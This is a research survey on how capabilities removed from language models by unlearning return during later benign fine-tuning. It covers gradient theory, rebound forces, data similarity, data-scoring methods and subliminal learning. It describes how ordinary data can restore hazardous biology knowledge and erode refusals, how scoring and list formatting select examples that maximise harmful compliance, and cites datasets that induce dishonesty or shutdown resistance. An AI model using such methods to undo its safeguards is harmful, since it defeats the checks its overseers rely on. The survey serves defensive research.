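A fall of 1.0 in loss is large. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so this fall would raise the probability of the right answer letter from 25%, the level of guessing, to 68%. Yet a cosine of 0.05 means the gradients are about 87 degrees apart, so two datasets can look almost unrelated by this measure and still affect each other a good deal over a long run.

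The gradients would be much closer to a right angle if they overlapped only by chance. Two random directions in a space of eight billion dimensions, one for each weight of a model like Llama-3-8B, typically have a cosine of around 0.00001. Real gradients can overlap far more because different subjects use the same weights. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes the word "John" to two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. Training on Bible questions could change that neuron and therefore change what the model says about password cracking.

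### Why the extrapolation fails

The rule is accurate for one small step. The change in L_F over a whole run is the sum of the changes at each step, and the extrapolation to 1,000 steps is wrong because it assumes that every step changes L_F by the same amount as the first.

The most predictable difference is that the task gradient shrinks as the model learns the task. If the gradient's length halved every 200 steps and everything else stayed the same, 1,000 steps would lower the loss on the removed material by about 0.28 instead of 1.0.

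The angle also changes during training. Early steps may teach the model something that the task and the removed material share, such as how to read a question, while later steps may concern only the task. The similarity would then start high and fade. It can also grow, as in the gate example, where improving the stored knowledge k does not affect the score until the gate a moves away from zero. This is one reason the order of the data can matter. A dataset of harmless biology might seem to have no effect when a forecaster measures its gradient on the altered model, but have a large effect after the customer has trained on something else.

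The next term in the approximation is ½ η² g_T · H g_T, where H measures how the slope of L_F changes from point to point. This term is tiny for a small learning rate but can be important for a large one, and it can raise or lower L_F even when the two gradients are at right angles.

Few developers use plain gradient steps. Adam, a popular optimizer, rescales the step for each weight according to that weight's past gradients. The first-order rule still works if the rescaled step replaces η g_T, but the cosine between the raw gradients may be misleading. With a low-rank adapter, only the gradients for the adapter's weights matter. A forecaster could measure the gradients again every hundred steps, but would then have to do much of the training before making the forecast.

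### Rebound and driving forces

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) extended the gradient calculation to study how training changes the probability S that a model's reply belongs to a chosen class. They focused on safe replies but also applied the theory to unlearning. There, the class consists of replies that don't express the removed knowledge, so unlearning raises S and regrowth lowers it.

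When a model trains on text, the gradient at each position has a simple form. It is the set of probabilities q that the model gave to the possible next tokens, minus the probabilities p found in the data. A step therefore pushes the predictions in the direction p − q. For a reply of a single token, Huang and colleagues' result comes down to

ΔS ≈ η S (1 − S) (π₊ − π₋) · K (p − q)

Here π₊ and π₋ are the model's next-token probabilities on the test question when its reply withholds the knowledge and when its reply reveals it, respectively. The symbols p and q refer to the training example. The kernel K measures how strongly a change in the model's prediction on the training example affects its prediction on the test question. Huang and colleagues build K from dot products between the gradients of individual predictions, so it plays the same role as g_F · g_T in the first-order rule. For longer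 texts, they add up the effect over every pair of positions.

Multiplying out the last bracket gives two terms, called forces in the paper. The driving force, (π₊ − π₋) · K p, represents the influence of the new data. It lowers S when the kernel connects the training text more strongly to replies that reveal the knowledge than to replies that withhold it. A harmless biology text might therefore lower S without containing any of the removed facts.

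The rebound force, −(π₊ − π₋) · K q, comes from the model's own predictions. Each training step moves probability from what the model was predicting to what the data contains. If unlearning has left a model likely to reply "I don't know" even to ordinary questions, almost any normal dataset will make that reply less likely, and the kernel will carry some of that change over to the hazardous questions.

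The rebound should be stronger when the model learned to withhold the knowledge using few different tokens. As a simple example, suppose that changing one token's score on the training example changes only that token's score on the test question, and that the model makes the same predictions on both. If the model withholds the knowledge 90% of the time, always with the same token, and splits its revealing replies evenly between two others, the rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.85. If it spread its withholding replies evenly over ten tokens instead, the force would be only −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.04.

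Huang and colleagues tested this idea on safety training. They taught Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to respond safely to harmful requests, using four sets of replies that ranged from a single fixed refusal to answers in ten styles. They then trained the models on the everyday instructions in Alpaca, where the driving force should be small. At the same level of safety, models trained on a narrower range of replies lost their safe behaviour faster. The theory predicts this result, but they did not measure the forces, which is impractical in models of this size. They also tested refusals rather than a removed capability.

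Another of their experiments helps explain why the score just after removal predicts regrowth so poorly. They trained Gemma-2-2B on safe replies, then on unsafe ones until its safety rate returned to its starting level. The model still gave the earlier safe replies a higher probability than it had before any of this training. In one run, the average log-probability per token rose from −1.376 at the start to −1.041 after the longest course of safety training and its reversal, making a typical token about 40% more probable. Models with longer safety training also relearned the safe behaviour faster. Equal safety rates had hidden the effects of different training, and something similar may have happened with the RMU and gradient-difference versions of Gemma 4.

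Huang and colleagues limit their explanation of regrowth in two ways. It covers methods that work directly on the model's predictions, such as gradient ascent and NPO, but not RMU, which works on internal signals. It also covers only knowledge that a model acquired through fine-tuning, because the theory assumes that the kernel's relative pattern stays roughly stable, and they don't expect this to hold during pretraining. Facts about TOFU's invented authors meet this condition because models learn them through fine-tuning, but models learn the hazardous biology in WMDP during pretraining, so the theory can only suggest an explanation for the WMDP results.

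This limit matters because tests on knowledge added by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from pretraining, according to a later version of Deeb and Roger's abstract. A theory that worked perfectly on TOFU might therefore still underestimate how easily hazardous biology knowledge returns.

### Movement back along the line of the erasure

In a very small network, researchers can read the stored knowledge directly from the weights. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used two-layer networks that learned logical formulas. A formula was true if any of its clauses was true, and a clause was true when every input in its group was on, for example inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15. The researchers treated each clause as a concept, removed one, and trained the network on examples of the others.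 They counted the removed clause as recovered if the network recognised at least 80% of its examples within 60 passes through the data.

The result depended heavily on how the clause was removed. After gradient ascent, it came back in 46% of runs, with a median of 37 passes. Another method subtracts a task vector, which is the change in the weights when the network gets better at the clause. After this method, the clause came back in 83% of runs, with a median of 14 passes. It never came back after distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate the original using only data without the removed clause.

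This may be because gradient ascent and task vectors left the pattern in the weights that encodes the clause almost intact, while distillation did not. The pattern's cosine distance from the original was at most 0.017 for the first two methods and about 1 for distillation (0 means the same direction and 1 a right angle). The distilled student is close to a model trained only on the retained data, which has no old encoding for later training to repair.

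Kodama and colleagues then tested whether later training moved the weights along the line between the erased weights and the original ones. After removal with a task vector, an average of at least 99% of the movement in the removed clause's weights lay along that line, even when the training data concerned unrelated clauses. They concluded that the network tends to restore its original encoding and that random drift explains the movement poorly.

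Kodama and colleagues are probably right that the weights did not drift at random, because two random directions would give an average of about 42% for a clause with four inputs. The evidence for a pull towards the removed knowledge in particular is weaker, because the weights for clauses that had not been removed moved along the same kind of line, with averages between 96% and 99%. The measure also ignores whether the weights moved back towards their original values or further away.

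All the inputs in a clause play the same role, so the removal and the later training may match simply because each raises or lowers those inputs' weights together. The two changes would then align even if nothing tended to return the network to its earlier state. A large language model has no such symmetry between its weights, so the near-perfect alignment may not carry over.

### Fast suppression and slow loss

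Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured how long a model keeps knowledge that it has stopped using. They invented a grammar in which every symbol can expand in several equivalent ways, and trained a small language model on text that used all of them. They then fine-tuned it on text that used only some, leaving out three of each symbol's six expansions in the main experiment. They did not use an unlearning method to suppress the omitted expansions.

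The share of deleted rules in the model's own text soon fell from about half to nearly zero. But when the preceding text contained deleted rules, the model could still use them to predict what came next, and its internal signals represented a deleted expansion and a surviving one as equivalent. The model's ability to interpret the deleted rules began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training.

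The two kinds of forgetting also respond differently to the learning rate, η. Luo and colleagues found that the time to lose the behaviour was proportional to 1/η, while the time to lose the internal representation was proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the first time and quadruples the second. The first pattern is expected if training pushes the weights steadily in one direction, because the distance they travel in t steps is then proportional to η × t. The second is expected if random noise in the steps drives the change, because steps in random directions partly cancel and the distance grows only as η × √t.

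Luo and colleagues saw a similar gap in a model that had learned two languages and then trained on only one. In the grammar model, they could also change the slow part of the process, the fading of the representations. Weight decay, a common setting that steadily shrinks the weights, made it happen sooner, while a pull towards the pretrained weights delayed or prevented it.

If unlearning behaves the same way, a developer who stops as soon as the test score falls will usually have suppressed the knowledge without erasing it. The slow drift also suggests that regrowth might not last. Later training could bring a capability back within a few hundred steps and then, if the training data never requires it, gradually wear away the underlying knowledge. But unlearning methods such as RMU are designed to change the model's internal signals, so their timescales may be quite different.

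### Where the predictions differ

Together, the rebound and driving forces are the first-order rule applied to the probability of a type of reply instead of to a loss. Wrappers are one reason the gradients of apparently unrelated tasks might point the same way. The accounts are partly compatible, but they give a forecaster different reasons to worry about a dataset.

If the driving force is larger than the rebound, the content of the data should matter most, and a harmless biology text should restore hazardous biology sooner than a cookbook. If the rebound is larger, a wide range of datasets should have much the same effect, and results should differ mainly between altered models. Testing this would require training several altered models on several datasets with the same training recipe. Jin and colleagues' results come from a single dataset, so they can't show whether the rebound was strong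 or the data happened to suit the removed knowledge.

The trigger and the output block lead to different predictions about which training subjects will restore the capability. An output block that affects all text interferes with ordinary tasks, so training on almost anything could weaken it. A trigger that responds only to hazardous text stays inactive during maths training, so the gradients should change it little.

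The experimental evidence for this is mixed. According to 新智元, NPO produces an output block, while RMU scrambles a model's signals on hazardous text and so resembles a trigger. Tian and Zhou's results fit the prediction, since training on Wikipedia text largely reversed NPO but barely affected RMU. In the maths experiment and in Jin and colleagues' biology tests, however, training reversed RMU much more than NPO. Perhaps RMU also disturbs the model's signals on some harmless text, which ordinary training would then correct. Stronger training might also change the weights that the trigger depends on without activating it.

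The accounts also differ on what happens in a long training run. If training removes a wrapper, the capability should come back early and then level off, as it did in Tian and Zhou's NPO version. If Luo and colleagues' slow drift applies, the score should eventually fall again. Jin and colleagues stopped after about 500 steps and Doshi and Stickland after 1,000, which may have been too soon to see a decline.

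An experimenter could check for random drift by halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps. As long as the steps are small, the first-order rule predicts about the same regrowth, because it depends only on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Random drift would move the weights about 30% less.

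## Predicting regrowth from the content of the training data

After removing a capability, a developer may have a dozen datasets waiting for the next round of training. The starting model is the same for all of them, so a forecast of which are risky has to rely on differences between the datasets. The obvious guess is that datasets closer in subject to the removed material will bring back more of the capability.

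### Shared subject

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found early support for this guess. They used several unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. They then fine-tuned the models on a small set of background paragraphs that a GPT model had written from public articles. They made sure the paragraphs answered none of the test questions. The models answered 70 WMDP questions without seeing the answer options, and GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10. A model unlearned with gradient ascent averaged 1.27 before the fine-tuning and 6.2 after, close to its rating before unlearning.

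The ratings probably overstate how much knowledge returned. The unlearned models often wrote broken fragments, so training on any normal prose might have improved their answers. The paragraphs were also based on particular WMDP questions, so they were closer to the removed material than most customers' data would be. For models unlearned with RMU, Hu and colleagues could restore multiple-choice performance but not written completions.

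A more careful test of relatedness used lists of first names. A Llama-2-7B model memorised lists containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearned them. Further training on extracts that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark" brought "Mark" back. A stronger original association made recovery much more likely. After 17 training steps, the pair returned in every test if the original data had contained it seven times, in 23% of tests if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once.

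The English extracts restored the pair every time, but other texts did so much less often. Women's names restored it in 20% of tests, while gibberish and Japanese text ending in "Anthony" each restored it in 9%. Hu and colleagues concluded that related text works better. Being the same kind of text as the forgotten material seems to have mattered more than sharing a word with it, since the Japanese text contained the crucial name but did no better than gibberish, and the women's names did better without it.

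Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) made the relatedness of the training text part of a benchmark in *BLUR*. For each subject, they prepared a closely related text, a loosely related text and 20 paragraphs of lorem ipsum, a mock-Latin filler text. For WMDP, the closely related text was the background material from the earlier study, and the loosely related text was general college biology. They also tested knowledge of Harry Potter and of 200 famous people. They measured how much of the original model's answer the altered model reproduced in the same order, allowing gaps, as a share of the original answer.

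| Removed subject and method | After removal | Close text | Looser text | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP, NPO | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter, NPO | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Famous people, gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Famous people, NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

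The WMDP and Harry Potter results follow the expected order, but the results for famous people do not. The more loosely related text in that case was about car brands, and it restored about as much as text about films and celebrities.

Some of the WMDP gains may also come from repairs to the models' writing. Under the original model, answers to the hazardous questions had a perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is) of 1.5 before removal and 229 after gradient ascent. A model that badly damaged would share more words with the original's answers as soon as it wrote ordinary sentences again.

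### The same number of steps for every dataset

Yoon, Hong and colleagues, in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in how BLUR compared the texts. BLUR trained each model on its text once, and because the texts differed in length, some models took more gradient steps than others. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single test at the end could miss the peak. On WMDP, the two biology texts got the same number of steps, but the more loosely related one had produced more recovery after two steps and less by the end.

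Yoon and colleagues repeated the experiments with the same number of training steps on every text. They tested the model after each step and reported the highest score. Most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared. For Harry Potter, even the filler text restored about as much of the removed knowledge as text about Harry Potter did.

Taking the highest score suits a forecast of whether the capability will pass a threshold at any point within a training budget, but chance fluctuations can inflate that score. A bigger concern is that the budgets were tiny, at 9 steps for WMDP, 30 for Harry Potter and 4 for famous people. Jin and colleagues trained their altered models for about 500 steps. Such short runs would miss differences between datasets that take longer to appear.

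### Shared wording

Yoon and colleagues proposed that similar wording matters more than a shared subject. They measured the similarity of two sentences as

Sim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

where |s| is the number of characters in a sentence and d the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sentence into the other. "She was born in Rome" and "She was born in Lima" are both 20 characters long and three substitutions apart, so their similarity is 1 − 3/20 = 0.85. The similarity of two datasets is the average over all pairs of sentences.

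Yoon and colleagues used TOFU's invented authors to separate subject from wording. They started from a Llama-2-7B chat model that had learned about all 200 authors and made it unlearn ten. The test questions gave details such as a date and place of birth and asked for the author's full name. One training set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born or what they wrote, and had a similarity of 0.23 to the test questions and answers. The other set asked for the full names of different authors and had a similarity of 0.45.

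In one comparison, the questions about the same authors restored none of the names, even after 47 steps, while the questions about different authors restored 20% after 11 steps and 80% after 23. Neither dataset made a retain-only model produce any of the names, so the returning names must have come from what unlearning had left in the weights. The pattern held for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, which trains a model to imitate the original on the retain set and diverge from it on the forget set. SCRUB made the names disappear fastest, but the questions about different authors restored all of them.

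The data about the same authors failed even though it was full of their names. One question asked in which city Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the answer repeated his name alongside Kuwait City. Training on such examples did not help the model say who had been born in Kuwait City.

However, the experiment changed the task as well as the wording. The questions about different authors gave the model practice at the tested task, which was to name an author from birth details. The questions about the same authors mostly gave a name and asked for some other detail. Training on questions that ask for names in unfamiliar wording would help show whether the wording or the task was responsible.

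To explain the result, Yoon and colleagues divided each answer into two kinds of token. Template tokens are the stock phrasing, such as "The full name of the author is", and keyword tokens are the name itself. They then tracked the ratio of the average losses:

loss ratio = L_template / L_keyword

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the model was losing the stock phrasing faster than the names. Supplying the opening of the answer confirmed this. The model continued with the right name about 90% of the time, even after it had stopped producing the name unaided.

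Unlearning had mostly blocked the model from retrieving the name. Training on questions about other authors restored the stock phrasing, and the model then produced the old names again. The first-order gradient rule is consistent with this result, since the average gradient from those questions was much closer to the test questions' gradient than the gradient from questions about the same authors was.

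### Rephrasing the forget set

If unlearning mainly acts on a repeated phrase, varying the phrase should make it act on the facts instead. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the questions in the forget set in many styles and discarded versions that changed the meaning or were too alike. The similarity between the forget set and the questions about different authors fell from 0.45 to 0.22.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the rewritten set, those questions no longer restored any names, and writing the opening of the answer for the model stopped working too. The loss ratio settled near 1, so the phrasing and the names were about equally suppressed. Llama-3-8B, which is free to download, wrote paraphrases that worked nearly as well as GPT-4o's.

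Rephrasing the forget set also reduced the damage to other knowledge, because the names disappeared in fewer steps. The model's answers about the 190 retained authors had a word-overlap score of 0.10 with the original forget set and 0.41 with the rewritten one. The 0.10 score means that ordinary gradient ascent also damaged much of the knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

So far the remedy has worked only in an easy test, where the later training used the old question form and the rewritten forget set no longer resembled it. A dataset with questions in many styles would be a harder test. Some kinds of knowledge also can't be rephrased. *When Forgotten Facts Return* points out that a fact in a knowledge graph consists of a subject, a relation and an object, so there is no other way to word it.

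### From invented authors to virology

Because fictional biographies are extremely repetitive, Yoon and colleagues also tested knowledge from pretraining. They made Llama-2-7B unlearn Harry Potter and then trained it on trivia about other fictional worlds, with questions such as "What is Frodo Baggins's birthday?" Its answers to ten Harry Potter questions improved sharply, and some checkpoints scored above the original model. Training on text about Harry Potter himself had little effect, even though the text partly or fully answered five of the ten questions.

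Scores above the original level suggest that some of the gain came from learning how to answer trivia questions, but measuring how much would require a retain-only model.

In an experiment on WMDP, researchers took a passage about blood-pressure enzymes from the forget set and replaced the words that answered five test questions with unrelated words. Training on the altered passage restored the answers almost completely after about 24 steps. Training on nonsense questions in the same form as the test questions restored much less. This suggests that data resembling the removed text brings back more of a capability than data resembling the test. But customers are unlikely to have a near-copy of the forget set, so the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary data.

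The evidence from BLUR's texts is weaker still. Yoon and colleagues calculated how similar each text was to the removed material, and all nine similarities were between 0.18 and 0.23. Three of them were for lorem ipsum, which scored 0.18 or 0.19, so the formula may give about that value for any two unrelated texts. The differences are too small to support a claim that wording explains the results.

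The formula also works poorly on varied data because it penalizes differences in length. Turning a short sentence into a long one takes at least as many insertions as the difference in length, so the similarity can't exceed the shorter length divided by the longer. A 40-character question and a 200-character sentence from a research paper can score at most 0.2, however alike their grammar. Measures that compare grammatical structure avoid some of this problem, and Yoon and colleagues got the same ordering on TOFU with two of them.

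A broad skill such as virology probably has no single template for later training to rebuild, because a model learns it from thousands of documents. The forget set for hazardous biology is varied, with research papers by many writers, yet large removals failed when Jin and colleagues trained on general instructions, and RMU failed after training on school maths problems. Neither dataset has much in common with virology papers in subject or wording, so for hazardous biology, low similarity is not evidence that a dataset is safe. Shared wording may well raise the risk when the removed material is uniform, such as customer records or form letters.

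The most durable removal method can also differ between experiments. On TOFU, models trained to reply "I don't know" regained nearly all the names within a few steps of training on similar questions, faster than models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO. In the maths experiment on Llama-3-8B, the same method produced the most durable removal.

### Scoring each example by its effect on the model

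Comparing texts leaves out the model that will train on them. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) scored ordinary training examples by their likely effect on a particular model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, to find which harmless examples would make it stop refusing dangerous requests. They checked the scores by training on the selected examples. Lost refusals are only an analogy for regrowth, but the scoring problem is similar.

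In their first method, they represented each example by the model's internal signals at its last token, and looked for examples close to harmful replies. The second method used gradients. They calculated the average gradient of ten harmful replies, g_harm, and the average gradient of safe replies to the same requests, g_safe. The score of an ordinary example z with gradient g(z) was

score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

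They scaled the gradients to equal length because short examples otherwise ranked highest. They used only the first ten tokens of each reply, which usually show whether the model will refuse.

They then trained the model on either the 100 highest-scoring or the 100 lowest-scoring examples and sent it 520 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that got a fully harmful answer. Before this training, it was zero.

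| How they chose the 100 examples | Alpaca: highest / lowest | Dolly: highest / lowest | GSM8K maths: highest / lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 13.0 | 8.2 | 41.0 |
| Gradients, harmful replies only | 46.6 / 53.1 | 4.9 / 47.9 | – |
| Gradients, harmful minus safe | 66.5 / 3.8 | 53.3 / 17.5 | 53.4 / 19.4 |
| Internal signals | 71.0 / – | 31.8 / – | 18.3 / 47.3 |

In the row for harmful replies alone, gradient similarity put the examples from Dolly, a collection of everyday instructions, in the wrong order. Ranking datasets by gradient similarity to a forget set could fail in the same way. Subtracting the gradient of the safe replies corrected the order on Dolly. The internal signals worked very well on Alpaca but ranked the maths problems backwards.

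The subtraction may help because it cancels what harmful and safe replies have in common, such as being fluent English answers to the same request, and leaves the direction that separates complying from refusing. The formula of Huang et al. also uses a difference, between replies that withhold the knowledge and replies that reveal it. A regrowth score could do the same by replacing the harmful replies with correct answers on the removed subject, and the safe replies with the altered model's own uninformative answers. He et al. tested no unlearned model, so we don't yet know whether such a score would work.

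Many of the highest-scoring examples were lists or maths problems. To test whether the format mattered, He and colleagues rewrote the answers in 100 random examples as lists, keeping the subject matter the same. Harmful answers rose from 13.0% with the original versions to 55.5% with the lists.

The scores also worked for other models, but less well. After training on the 100 Alpaca examples selected for Llama-2-7B using internal signals, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 57.0% of requests, compared with 25.9% after training on random examples. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 49.3% and 34.2%.

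### The same data in different models

The kind of similarity to harmful data that makes harmless training data dangerous seems to differ between models. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, studied models that take speech as input, so a harmless recording can resemble a harmful one in what the speaker says or in how it sounds. They fine-tuned three models on the quarter of a harmless dataset that was closest to harmful recordings in content or in sound.

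Training Kimi-Audio on the recordings closest in meaning raised its rate of harmful answers from 4.6% to 87.1%, compared with 34.6% for those closest in sound and 5.4% for a random quarter. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate was higher after training on the recordings closest in sound (23.5%) than on those closest in meaning (9.4%). For Audio Flamingo 3, training on the recordings closest in sound lowered the rate from 7.7% to 2.9%. Roh and colleagues attribute these differences to how each model converts sound into the signals that its language model receives.

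Individual figures may be noisy. A random half of the data left Kimi-Audio at 2.9%, while a random three-quarters took it to 32.7%. But noise of that size would not easily explain the gap between 87.1% and 5.4%.

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, kept the content of the training data constant and varied the language. They translated 1,000 harmless English instructions and answers into eight other languages and fine-tuned six small models on each version. A forecast based only on subject matter would be the same for all nine languages.

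Gemma-3-1B originally complied with 30.2% of harmful English requests. Training raised this to 65.5% with English data and 76.8% with Hindi data. For Llama-3.2-1B, English data raised compliance from 34.5% to 38.4%, and Hindi data raised it to 50.5%. Qwen3-0.6B's compliance fell from 83.2% to 69.8% with English data and 36.5% with Hindi data, though Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the training had damaged this very small model.

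Both studies measured the loss of refusals. If removed capabilities return in a similar way, a list of risky datasets drawn up for one model needs checking before it is used for another.

### Projecting data onto a direction inside the model

Researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025. These are directions in a model's internal signals that correspond to a trait, such as a tendency to flatter. One way to find such a direction is to average the signals over text that shows the trait and subtract the average over text that does not:

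v = mean h(with the trait) − mean h(without it)

A forecaster can run the candidate data through the model and average h · v / |v| over the examples, where h is the list of numbers the model computes at a chosen layer and v is the direction of the trait. A high average means the data lies far along that direction. The forecaster should compare this average with the average for replies the model would have written itself, since training on text much like its own output is likely to change it little.

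This counts as a forecast only if the forecaster calculates it before training. Hawkins and colleagues built a similar direction from harmful and harmless requests, but they measured how far it had moved after fine-tuning. Even then, the distance was a poor guide to how compliance had changed. English data moved the direction furthest in five of the six models, yet often changed their compliance least. The smallest movements went with the largest increases in compliance in the two Llama models, but small movements went with more refusals in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B.

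*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) uses persona vectors to audit finished models, on the grounds that prompting alone does not reveal which behaviours a model hides. This method examines the model itself, whereas a forecast has to work from the training data. Persona vectors may not be stable enough for either purpose. According to *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a model encodes the same trait differently depending on its persona, so detectors built for the standard assistant may work less well on other personas. Unlearning also changes a model's internal signals, so a vector found in the original model might not fit the altered one.

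### Reading the data

A developer could also read a sample of the data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. Using an automated search, they found 6,575 small datasets that look like ordinary training data but change a model's behaviour in an unrelated way. The datasets covered eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. They showed a selection of 64 datasets to machine-learning researchers, who correctly predicted a side effect in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was correct in 86%.

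Ye and colleagues searched for datasets that would surprise a reader, so these figures don't give the success rate on ordinary data. They also cite a real case in which Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills that turned out to make the model more dishonest. Using a language model to review data looks worthwhile, but the side effects in this study were behaviours. Predicting that maths problems will bring back a capability such as virology may be harder, because it depends on what unlearning did to the particular model.

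One of their search methods gives some support to gradient-based forecasts. It trains a program to write examples and rewards each one for its first-order effect on the log-probability of answers that show the behaviour minus that of neutral answers. This difference resembles He and colleagues' subtraction, and the method produced working datasets across the range of behaviours. Because the score can guide the construction of such datasets, it contains information about what training will do, but it may not be able to rank datasets that weren't designed this way.

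### Traits that no reader can see

Training data can carry a trait that is not visible in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning between two copies of the same model. They gave one copy, the teacher, a trait such as a fondness for a particular animal, and had it write something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. The other copy, the student, trained on those lists and acquired the same trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes the patterns in such data as invisible to human inspection, so no filter based on subject or wording could be expected to catch them.

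A short calculation suggests why this might matter for regrowth. Suppose that the altered model has weights θ and the original has weights θ + δ, so that δ is the removal in reverse. If δ is small, their outputs on a given text differ by about Jδ, where J records how the outputs respond to each weight. Now train the altered model to imitate the original on that text by reducing ½|Jδ|². A gradient step changes the weights by η JᵀJδ, and its dot product with δ is

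δ · (η JᵀJδ) = η |Jδ|²

This can't be negative, so the step never points away from the original weights, whatever the text is about. The value is zero if the removal left the outputs on that text unchanged. Training the model to imitate the original on recipes would therefore do little to reverse a removal that affects only hazardous text, but it would start to reverse one that changes everything the model writes. Real removals may be too large for this approximation, and a step towards the original weights doesn't necessarily restore the capability.

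The situation is realistic because developers use one model's answers to train another. A developer might have the original model write the instruction data for the altered one, then remove every answer that mentions biology. Training on the filtered text could still make the altered model more like the original.

There is now some evidence that subliminal learning can strengthen a skill. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, until it was right 95.2% of the time. The teacher then answered unrelated instructions from Alpaca. A student trained on those answers improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. The student could already count letters to some extent, which makes the case more relevant to regrowth, since a suppressed capability is also partly present. But letter counting is a narrow skill that nobody had removed from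 the student, and the result is not direct evidence about hazardous knowledge.

The effect may also depend on how the model is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that it was strongest at intermediate adapter sizes and disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on details such as whether training and testing used the same system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). A developer could check for the effect by training two copies of the altered model on answers to the same harmless instructions, using the original model's answers for one copy and an unrelated model's answers for the other. If only the original model's answers brought the capability back, the cause would be the source of the data, and a content filter would have missed it.

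## What measurements of skill transfer and task similarity can predict

A forecaster can measure how training on a dataset changes other skills, rather than judging the dataset by its text. The direct way is to train a model on one task and record how much its performance on another changes. Repeating this for many pairs of tasks fills a transfer matrix, with a row for each training task and a column for each test task. To forecast regrowth, the rows would be harmless datasets, the columns would be models with a capability removed, and each entry would be the number of points that capability regained.

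### Transfer matrices

In *Taskonomy*, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) measured transfer between 26 vision tasks, such as detecting edges and estimating the distance to each part of a scene. They built a dataset of 4 million indoor images and labelled every image for every task, so that differences between images would not be mistaken for differences between tasks. They trained one network per task and froze the part that turns an image into internal signals. Then, for each target task, they trained a small network to perform it using the signals from another task's network.

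Errors in estimating depth and errors in naming a room have no common unit, so Zamir and colleagues compared source tasks in pairs for each target task. If one source did better than another on 75% of the test images, the ratio was 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. They combined these ratios into one score per source. These scores rank the sources, but forecasting regrowth also requires an estimate of how much training will raise the removed capability's test score, because regrowth is defined by a threshold on that score.

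Filling the matrix took about 3,000 transfer networks, many of which combined several sources, and 47,886 GPU hours, or about five and a half years on a single GPU.

Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, did something similar for language. They used BERT, an early language model with 110 million weights, and 33 tasks of three kinds: classifying texts, answering questions, and labelling each word in a sentence, for example by part of speech. They fine-tuned BERT on a source task and then on a target task, and calculated the relative gain

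g = (p_both − p_target) / p_target

where p_target is the score after training on the target alone and p_both the score when the source came first. A rise from 50 to 60 is a gain of 0.2, or 20%.

Vu and colleagues tested over 3,000 combinations of tasks and amounts of data. When the target had only 1,000 training examples, the best question-answering source raised scores on question-answering targets by 63% on average. The best word-labelling source raised those scores by 39%, though only 6 of the 11 targets benefited from any word-labelling source. Training on part-of-speech tagging greatly improved results on DROP, a test of reasoning about paragraphs, which they found hard to explain. The return of hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B after maths training is similarly surprising.

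Both teams trained on the source task and then on the target, so they measured how much easier the target had become to learn. In a regrowth test, nobody trains on the removed material. Training on a source task could make virology easier to learn without immediately making the model better at it, so even a complete matrix of these results would not quite measure regrowth.

### Transfer has a direction

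Transfer between two tasks can be much stronger in one direction than the other, and a distance between the tasks can't capture this difference because it is the same both ways. Zamir and colleagues found that transfer worked better from surface normals, the directions in which surfaces face, to depth than from depth to normals. They had expected a network trained to estimate depth to help with normals, because normals can be derived from depth by simple calculus.

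The recovery of a removed capability could also depend on the direction of transfer. Maths training restored hazardous biology in one altered model, but we can't infer that biology training would restore maths in a model that had lost it. A forecast based only on a symmetric similarity score would be the same in both cases.

Achille, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *Task2Vec*, showed how much this can matter. Their method describes each task by how strongly it depends on different parts of a standard network, called the probe. They trained only the probe's last layer on the task's labelled images, then calculated for every other weight

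F_i = E[ (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂w_i)² ]

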